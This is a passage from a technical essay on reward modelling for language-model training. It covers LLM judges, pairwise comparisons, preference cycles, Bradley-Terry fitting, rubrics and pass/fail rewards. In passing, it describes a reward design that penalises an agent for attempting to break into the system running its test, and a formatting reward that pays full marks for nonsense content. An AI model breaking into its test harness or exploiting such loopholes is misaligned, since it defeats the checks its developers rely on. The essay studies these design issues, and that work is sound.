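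| Model | Tasks with checkable answers | Other tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Nemotron 3 Nano | Mostly programs, with an LLM judge for some tasks | A separate LLM judge compares pairs and scores both responses |
| DeepSeek-V4 | Rules and test cases | The policy judges responses with the help of rubrics |
| Kimi K2 | Pass or fail | The policy compares pairs of responses against rubrics |

Developers have reasons for using LLM judges that are unrelated to cyclic preferences. NVIDIA cites research showing that judges that reason in words generalise better than Bradley-Terry models and are harder for a policy to exploit. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) finds that scalar reward models outperform these judges at 7 to 8 billion parameters but gain little from growing to 70 billion, whereas the judges improve substantially between 7 and 32 billion. The models compared differ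 in more than their output format, so the format may not explain the whole difference.

DeepSeek's last training stage doesn't use a reward. The company first trained more than ten specialist models with reinforcement learning. It then trained the final model $\pi$ to imitate the specialists $\pi_i$ on responses that the final model itself had written, by minimising

$$\sum_i w_i\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_i)$$

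where $w_i$ is the weight of each specialist. This step works however the specialists were trained. If one specialist were an equilibrium policy and had all the weight on some prompts, the final model would learn to reproduce its probabilities there. A developer could therefore try equilibrium training on one specialist, such as the one for creative writing, without rebuilding the rest of the pipeline.

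Closed laboratories such as OpenAI and Anthropic seldom publish the reward formulas or judging procedures for their current models. They might use pairwise preference models, equilibrium training or neither. Their silence is not evidence that they rely on scalar reward, and the published reports may not represent the whole industry.

### How pairwise verdicts become one number

NVIDIA sampled 16 responses to each prompt. Comparing every pair would have taken 120 calls to the judge, which it considered too much computation. Instead, it arranged the responses in a circle and compared each with the next, which takes 16 calls. Every response appears once in first position and once in second, which reduces position bias. Each response's basic reward is the average of its two helpfulness scores.

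The ranking score matters only if the two responses get the same helpfulness score. The training code then subtracts the ranking score from 3.5, adds the result to the first response's score and subtracts it from the second's. If both responses score 4 and the ranking score is 2, their scores become 5.5 and 2.5, a gap of 3 points. Two responses that score 4 and 3 have a gap of only 1, even though the judge rated one as more helpful. Training on average reward treats the size of these gaps as meaningful, but the judge's verdicts give no reason to count the first gap three times as much as the second.

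Other developers run more comparisons. For *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), NVIDIA used the same kind of judge to compare every pair of responses to a prompt, then combined the scores as before. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) also tries a method that needs fewer comparisons, which picks one response at random as a pivot and compares all the others with it. Both of its pairwise methods judge each pair in both orders and average the results into a reward.

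The table shows what each method requires for 16 responses, and how many of the 560 possible sets of three responses end up with all three pairs compared. Only those sets can reveal a three-way preference cycle.

| Method | Judge calls | Sets of three fully compared |
|---|---|---|
| Score each response alone | 16 | 0 |
| Circle | 16 | 0 |
| Random pivot, both orders | 30 | 0 |
| All pairs, one order | 120 | 560 |
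| All pairs, both orders | 240 | 560 |

The circle and the pivot save money by skipping the comparisons that would expose a cycle. Comparing all pairs exposes it, but averaging then removes it. In the running example, where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, the average win rates are 60% for A, 35% for B and 55% for C if the policy samples each response once. GRPO turns these rewards into advantages, which determine how strongly the update promotes or suppresses each response. *Precision Recall Controllable Radiology Report Generation* (2026), which trains a model to describe medical images, gives the usual formula:

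$$\hat A_k=\frac{R_k-\text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)+\epsilon}$$

Here $R_k$ is the reward of response $k$, and $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The advantages are 0.93 for A, −1.39 for B and 0.46 for C. The update therefore promotes A most, even though C usually beats A.

With 16 responses, averaging replaces 120 pairwise win rates with 16 numbers and discards the whole cyclic part of the preferences. If three responses form a cycle in which each beats the next 76% of the time, all three have an average win rate of 50% and the update does nothing, just as if annotators had no preference.

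Dividing by the standard deviation also amplifies noise. Suppose the preferences are almost purely cyclic and random error gives the three responses average win rates of 51%, 50% and 49%. Their advantages are then 1.22, 0 and −1.22, the same as for win rates of 90%, 50% and 10%, so the policy gets a large update in a direction set by noise. *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026), which reports five training runs on a later NVIDIA model, avoids this problem by subtracting the mean without dividing by the standard deviation.

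With the pivot method, the result depends on which pivot is drawn. In the running example, C gets the highest reward if A is the pivot, A gets it if B is the pivot, and B gets it if C is the pivot. Over many draws, the rewards average the same 60%, 35% and 55%.

### How the number changes during training

A response's average win rate against fresh responses depends on what the policy currently writes, so it isn't a fixed scalar reward. Suppose training has made response A so common that a group of 16 contains 14 copies of A, one B and one C. C now wins 68% of its comparisons on average, A wins 51% and B wins 13%, so the update promotes C, whereas a fixed scalar reward would go on promoting A.

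This average estimates the win rate against the current policy, which self-play algorithms such as SPPO also use to update the policy. Developers who compare all pairs of fresh responses are therefore close to self-play, even if they call their method ordinary reinforcement learning. A preference cycle doesn't show up in the rewards within a group, but it can still influence training from one round to the next. The latest policy may also keep cycling instead of converging, as it does in self-play without a penalty or correction. NVIDIA's method is probably closer to a fixed reward, because its judge learned to reproduce absolute helpfulness scores, and a response's score may depend little on the response it is compared with.

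Rewards in these pipelines also break IIA. NVIDIA added a bonus for short reasoning that depends on the other responses in the group:

$$0.5\left(1-\frac{\ell-\ell_{\min}}{\ell_{\max}-\ell_{\min}}\right)$$

Here $\ell$ is the length of a response's reasoning, and $\ell_{\min}$ and $\ell_{\max}$ are the shortest and longest in the group. NVIDIA then subtracts the group's average bonus, which doesn't affect the gap between two responses. If one response scores 4.0 with 3,000 tokens of reasoning, another scores 3.8 with 1,000, and these are the longest and shortest in the group, the second ends up 0.3 points ahead. If the group also contains a response with 21,000 tokens of reasoning, the first ends up 0.15 points ahead.

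Adding the third response reversed the order of the other two, as in the menu-dependent choice models. NVIDIA designed this effect to control length and did not learn it from annotators. The example shows that GRPO can use a menu-dependent reward as long as each response in the group gets a number.

### Tools that expect a score

With a scalar reward, a system can choose the best of several responses simply by scoring each one and keeping the highest. A pairwise judge can also choose through a knockout tournament, which takes only 15 comparisons for 16 responses. If the preferences form a cycle, however, the winner depends on the order of the matches. In the running example, if the more popular response always won its match, whichever response sat out the first match would win the tournament. NVIDIA also trained Nemotron 3 Nano to read several candidate solutions and pick the best directly,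 so selection no longer requires a score for each response.

Monitoring is harder to adapt. With a fixed reward model, developers can watch the average reward rise during training. The average win rate within a group of responses can't show progress because it is always 50%, since every win for one response is a loss for another. Developers can measure the win rate against a fixed opponent, such as the starting model, but a policy can improve against that opponent while losing to an earlier version of itself. To detect such cycles, they would have to keep several old versions and test each new one against all of them.

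Many researchers are adapting pairwise data to the existing tools instead of changing the tools. *IRPM* (2026) uses pairs to train a judge that scores responses one at a time, which is meant to avoid the computation that pairwise judges require during reinforcement learning. In training, the judge scores both responses in a pair several times and is rewarded for scores that put the preferred response above the rejected one. *PaTaRM* (2025) also trains a single-response judge from pairs and then uses it with GRPO. These judges take little compute to run and can be trained without absolute ratings, but scoring responses one at a time removes any preference cycle before the policy is trained.

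### What Bradley-Terry learns from data that don't fit it

Scalar reward might have lost ground by now if violating its assumptions made the learned rewards useless. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, explain why this doesn't happen. They prove that the Bradley-Terry loss has the form

$$L(r)=C+Z\;\mathbb{E}_{\{y,y'\}}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(p(y\text{ beats }y')\,\big\|\,\sigma(r(y)-r(y'))\big)\Big]$$

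where $p$ is the true win rate and the average runs over pairs as often as the dataset compares them. $C$ and $Z$ don't depend on the reward model. Each KL term measures how far the predicted win rate is from the true one, and is zero if they match. With unlimited data, training therefore finds the Bradley-Terry model that is closest to the real preferences, whether or not those preferences have a scalar representation.

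Pukdee and colleagues tested this on artificial data with 16 items. They altered the win rates so that no Bradley-Terry model fitted them, while keeping the closest such model the same. They then trained on samples of 128 to 131,072 comparisons. The table compares the results for the smallest and largest samples.

| Data | Error in the learned rewards | Average error in predicted win rates |
|---|---|---|
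| Fit Bradley-Terry | 0.24, falling to 0.10 | 6.9 points, falling to 2.8 |
| Don't fit Bradley-Terry | 0.25, falling to 0.07 | 10.2 points, falling to 6.6 |

The rewards converged to the closest model equally well in both cases, but some error in the win rates will remain no matter how much data the model gets. The test compares the rewards with the closest model, so it shows that training finds that model but not that the model is good enough.

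How accurately the ranking part alone predicts win rates depends on the size of the cyclic part. If the cyclic part of every preference score is at most 0.1, using only the ranking part changes each predicted win rate by no more than 2.5 percentage points. In the running example, the cyclic part is 1.15, and the closest Bradley-Terry model's misfit, measured by average KL, is only about 20% lower than that of a model that predicts 50% for every pair.

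Most real comparisons are probably closer to the mild case. LLM judges broke transitivity in roughly 5% to 15% of the sets of responses tested, and some of those violations were due to noise. But training concentrates on the best responses, which may be nearly equal in overall quality. If they are, the ranking part is small, and even a modest cycle can determine which response wins.

Because the formula takes an average, which model is "closest" also depends on the dataset. As the first section showed, comparing A with C somewhat more often than the other pairs puts C in first place instead of A. A pair that never appears has no influence. Raheja and Pochhi distinguish two approximations in RLHF. The first is converting pairs into scores, which discards information about how particular responses compare. The second is relying on a reward model trained on finite data to generalise to responses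 that the policy writes later. The closest-model result covers only the first. DPO still converts comparisons into implied scores. A pairwise preference model avoids the conversion but still has to generalise.

Pukdee and colleagues also offer a condition under which Bradley-Terry is exactly right. If a dataset is built by drawing each winner from one distribution $p_+$ and each loser independently from another, $p_-$, the preferences fit Bradley-Terry with a reward of

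$$r(y)=\log\frac{p_+(y)}{p_-(y)}$$

This design is realistic when one strong model writes all the winners and a weak model writes all the losers. The condition fails when someone produces the winner by editing the loser, because the two then share most of their text. Pukdee and colleagues suggest treating strong dependence between winner and loser as a warning that Bradley-Terry may not fit.

That warning can be a false alarm. Suppose annotators follow Bradley-Terry exactly and always compare two different responses. The winner and loser are then never the same response, but they sometimes would be if they were drawn independently. The independence condition therefore fails even though Bradley-Terry is correct. Dependence between winners and losers is a reason to test the model's fit, but it doesn't show that preferences are cyclic.

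Pukdee and colleagues trained simple reward models on 10,000 pairs from each of four preference datasets and tested them on UltraFeedback. Accuracy ranged from 74.0% for the model trained on HH-RLHF to 82.2% for the one trained on UltraFeedback itself. Pukdee and colleagues attribute much of the difference to how well the training pairs cover the differences that matter in the test, and to the size of the learned reward gaps. In the experiments described earlier, replacing Bradley-Terry with HRC raised accuracy on standard benchmarks by roughly 1 to 2.5 points. The tests aren't directly comparable, but a developer with a limited budget has good reason to improve the data first.

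### Too few responses per prompt

Many preference datasets have too few responses per prompt to show a cycle. NVIDIA's judge, for example, learned from samples each with a conversation and two candidate responses. A pairwise preference model might still learn cyclic preferences from such data by generalising across similar prompts, but the data contain no complete cycle to check its predictions against.

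Larger sets of responses are often ranked or rated, which rules out cyclic preferences. Nectar, a dataset used in *RankBuffer* (2026), ranks seven responses per prompt from best to worst. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) reports a dataset in which each scientist rated five research hypotheses. Its reward models were trained on pairs derived from those ratings.

Developers could collect suitable data with the same number of judgements by allocating them differently. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* trains on 164,000 pairs. That many judgements would cover all three pairs for about 54,700 prompts with three responses each. To separate cycles from annotators' mistakes, developers would also have to repeat each comparison. At ten judgements per pair, the same total would cover about 5,500 prompts. A reward model trained on so few prompts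 might generalise worse, so it would make sense to collect a small set of repeated comparisons to measure cycles and keep the large set of pairs for training.

LLM judges are already removing this obstacle. A pipeline that compares all pairs among 16 responses to each of 128 prompts produces, at every training step, more than 70,000 sets of three responses in which every pair has been compared. Developers could count the preference cycles in their logs with almost no extra computation. Those counts would describe the judge rather than human annotators, and position bias would inflate them unless the judge saw each pair in both orders.

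More responses would still leave gaps in the data. Menu-dependent models need data in which the same responses appear in menus of different sizes, and models of risk need choices between explicit gambles.

### Benchmarks with one correct ranking

Most reward-model benchmarks use one correct ranking of responses per prompt, which a scalar reward can reproduce, so they give developers little reason to represent cyclic preferences.

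Some evaluations require reward models to give each response a scalar score. *Evaluating Reward Model Generalization via Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions* (2026), for example, rescales each model's scores to a common range and counts the higher-scored response as preferred. A pairwise preference model that doesn't score responses individually can't be included unless its developers first convert its pairwise preferences into scores, which removes the feature that distinguishes it from a scalar model.

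Test labels can also hide any advantage of a more expressive model. When Pukdee and colleagues tested reward models on UltraFeedback, they replaced the original labels with the preferences of a scalar reward model. These labels can't contain a cycle, so a model that correctly represented cyclic human preferences would lose accuracy wherever it disagreed with the labels. This made sense for a study of how well scalar rewards generalise, but it couldn't reveal such an advantage. The study of scientists' ratings tested models only on pairs with different scores, which removed the cases where a scientist saw no difference.

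A fairer benchmark would collect several responses to each prompt, compare each pair repeatedly in both orders, and score models on how well they predict the resulting win rates. Scalar models would score badly where preferences are cyclic, as would models that predict cycles where preferences are transitive. The judging pipelines already produce most of this data, so the remaining work is mainly to collect human judgements and agree on a score.

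Even then, better predictions would not guarantee a better chatbot, as the experiments with HRC showed. Developers would also need to have people test the policies trained on each preference model.

### Tasks with checkable answers

Training on checkable tasks requires no preference data. A program runs the code or compares the answer with the correct one, then returns a reward of 1 for a pass or 0 for a fail. If passing and failing are the only outcomes that matter, ranking policies by their chance of passing satisfies all four vNM axioms. Expected reward, which equals that chance, is then the right objective, and a more expressive preference model would not improve on it.

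These tasks make up a large part of current training. NVIDIA lists about 350,000 of them for Nemotron 3 Nano:

| Task | Approximate number |
|---|---|
| Multiple-choice science and engineering questions | 135,000 |
| Competition mathematics | 121,000 |
| Following instructions | 49,000 |
| Competition coding | 22,000 |
| Questions about long documents | 12,000 |
| Output in a required format | 9,000 |
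| Using tools | 1,700 |

An LLM judge grades about 15,000 of these, including all the questions about long documents and 3,000 of the instruction-following tasks. The counts don't show how much of the training went to each kind, because NVIDIA fixed each domain's share of every batch. But they do show how much of the pipeline runs without any judgment about which of two responses is better.

A reward can satisfy the expected-utility axioms and still leave out what matters. For the formatting tasks, NVIDIA rewarded output that matched the required structure and deliberately did not score its content, so a document with the right fields and nonsense in them would receive the full reward. This failure comes from choosing the wrong thing to measure.

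Pass/fail rewards also don't distinguish between attempts with the same result. If every attempt at a difficult programming problem fails, they all get a reward of 0 and GRPO gets no training signal from them. *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* (2026) addresses this by having the policy compare attempts that had the same result. For each comparison, the policy also receives facts such as how many commands the agent ran after its last edit. It outputs a preference and how strong that preference is. The method then fits a score for each attempt, giving stronger preferences more weight, and uses the score to adjust the reward within limits that keep every pass above every failure.

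Training can therefore still use preference judgements where a program decides what is correct. Preferences among the failed attempts could also form cycles, but fitting a score to each attempt removes them. Checkable tasks are likely to become a greater obstacle to replacing scalar reward as developers build more of them, although this obstacle doesn't affect creative writing, advice and other work where no program can check quality.

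### Combining several scalar rewards

Developers can meet some of the need for richer preferences by combining several numbers, as rubrics do explicitly. In *Rubricon* (2026), a language model writes criteria that a judge can mark as passed or failed, and each criterion's importance determines its weight in the total. *RankBuffer* gives each prompt three to five criteria with weights from 1 to 5. A weighted total is still a scalar reward, but people can see which considerations it includes and change their weights.

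The way a rubric is made can also build in the assumption of a single ranking. *Rubricon* drafts five rubrics for each task and keeps the one whose criteria best separate a stronger model's responses from a weaker model's. A criterion on which the weaker model does better counts against its rubric, even if it measures something that users value. *RankBuffer* writes its criteria after showing a language model the seven Nectar responses in order, so the criteria have to explain that order.

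Scalar rewards can imitate strict priorities too. In the tool-use run of *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super*, an agent normally earns the share of the required criteria that it meets, minus a penalty for forbidden content. If it causes an unrequested side effect or breaks a rule about what it may change, its reward becomes

$$R=0.25\,c-0.25$$

where $c$ is presumably the share of criteria met. An attempt to break into the system that runs the test earns −0.25 whatever else the agent achieves. A run with a side effect can never earn more than 0, so it can't outrank a clean run that meets any of the criteria without producing forbidden content.

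Like any finite penalty, this always ranks clean runs above runs with side effects when outcomes are certain, but not always when they are uncertain. Suppose one policy always meets 60% of the criteria without side effects, for an average reward of 0.6. Another meets all of them but causes a side effect 10% of the time. Its average reward is 0.9, so training favors it, and would continue to until the chance of a side effect reached 40%. People probably want some trade-off of this kind in most office tasks.

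Separate rewards can also help show when two responses have no clear order. The model trained on scientists' ratings gives each hypothesis a vector of rewards, one for each dimension, and fits a Bradley-Terry model to each. A developer could choose to rank one hypothesis above another only if it scored higher on every dimension, as in the models of incomplete preferences. But if the dimensions were independent, two hypotheses would have a clear order only half the time with two dimensions and 6% of the time with five. The remaining pairs would give little guidance for training. Combining the rewards with weights avoids this by ranking every pair, including pairs the scientists might have declined to rank.

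These workarounds make replacing scalar reward less urgent because they handle multiple goals and many safety rules with familiar tools. They don't handle cyclic preferences, and they handle unranked options only if developers keep the rewards separate.

### Whether preferences are the right target

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), Tan Zhi-Xuan, Micah Carroll and colleagues question whether an AI system should match people's preferences at all, an objection that applies to scalar reward and to most of its proposed replacements. They argue that preferences carry too little information to capture what people value. Someone may prefer one reply to another because it is more honest or because it is kinder, and the choice alone doesn't record the reason. They also deny that rationality requires people to maximise expected utility, partly because some values may not be comparable.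 They propose that the people affected by a system negotiate and agree on standards suited to its social role, such as those for a good assistant, and that the system be aligned with those standards.

The objection is strongest when annotators change their criteria between comparisons. Suppose a patient asks about a drug, and annotators prefer answer A to B for its accuracy, B to C for its warmth, and C to A for its brevity. A scalar reward blends these reasons into a ranking, while an equilibrium policy preserves the cycle and gives different patients different answers. A standard for pharmacists might put accuracy first, so the patient would never get a less accurate answer because it was shorter or kinder. If a cycle comes from unsettled criteria, preserving it is not obviously better than averaging it away.

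Standards leave some of the same problems to solve. Somebody has to decide whether a particular response meets them, in a form that training can use. Rubric-based judging is one way to do this, but the judge still has to weigh the criteria against one another, and the result usually becomes a number. People may also disagree about the standards. If three groups rank three proposed standards in the orders that produce a Condorcet cycle, a majority will prefer another standard to whichever one the developer adopts.

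Zhi-Xuan and colleagues can reply that a choice among a few public standards is easier to debate and revise than millions of anonymous comparisons. This is an advantage only if the standards come from negotiation. In *RankBuffer*, a language model writes the rubrics from a ranking of existing responses. The rubrics make the criteria explicit, but they don't show whether the people affected would agree to them.

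The argument most weakens the case for equilibrium training, whose main justification is that it respects people's comparisons as they stand. It weakens the case for scalar reward less if developers treat the reward as a way to enforce a standard and don't claim that it measures what people want. It weakens the case for models with unranked options even less, because they can record that two values conflict without assigning an exchange rate between them.
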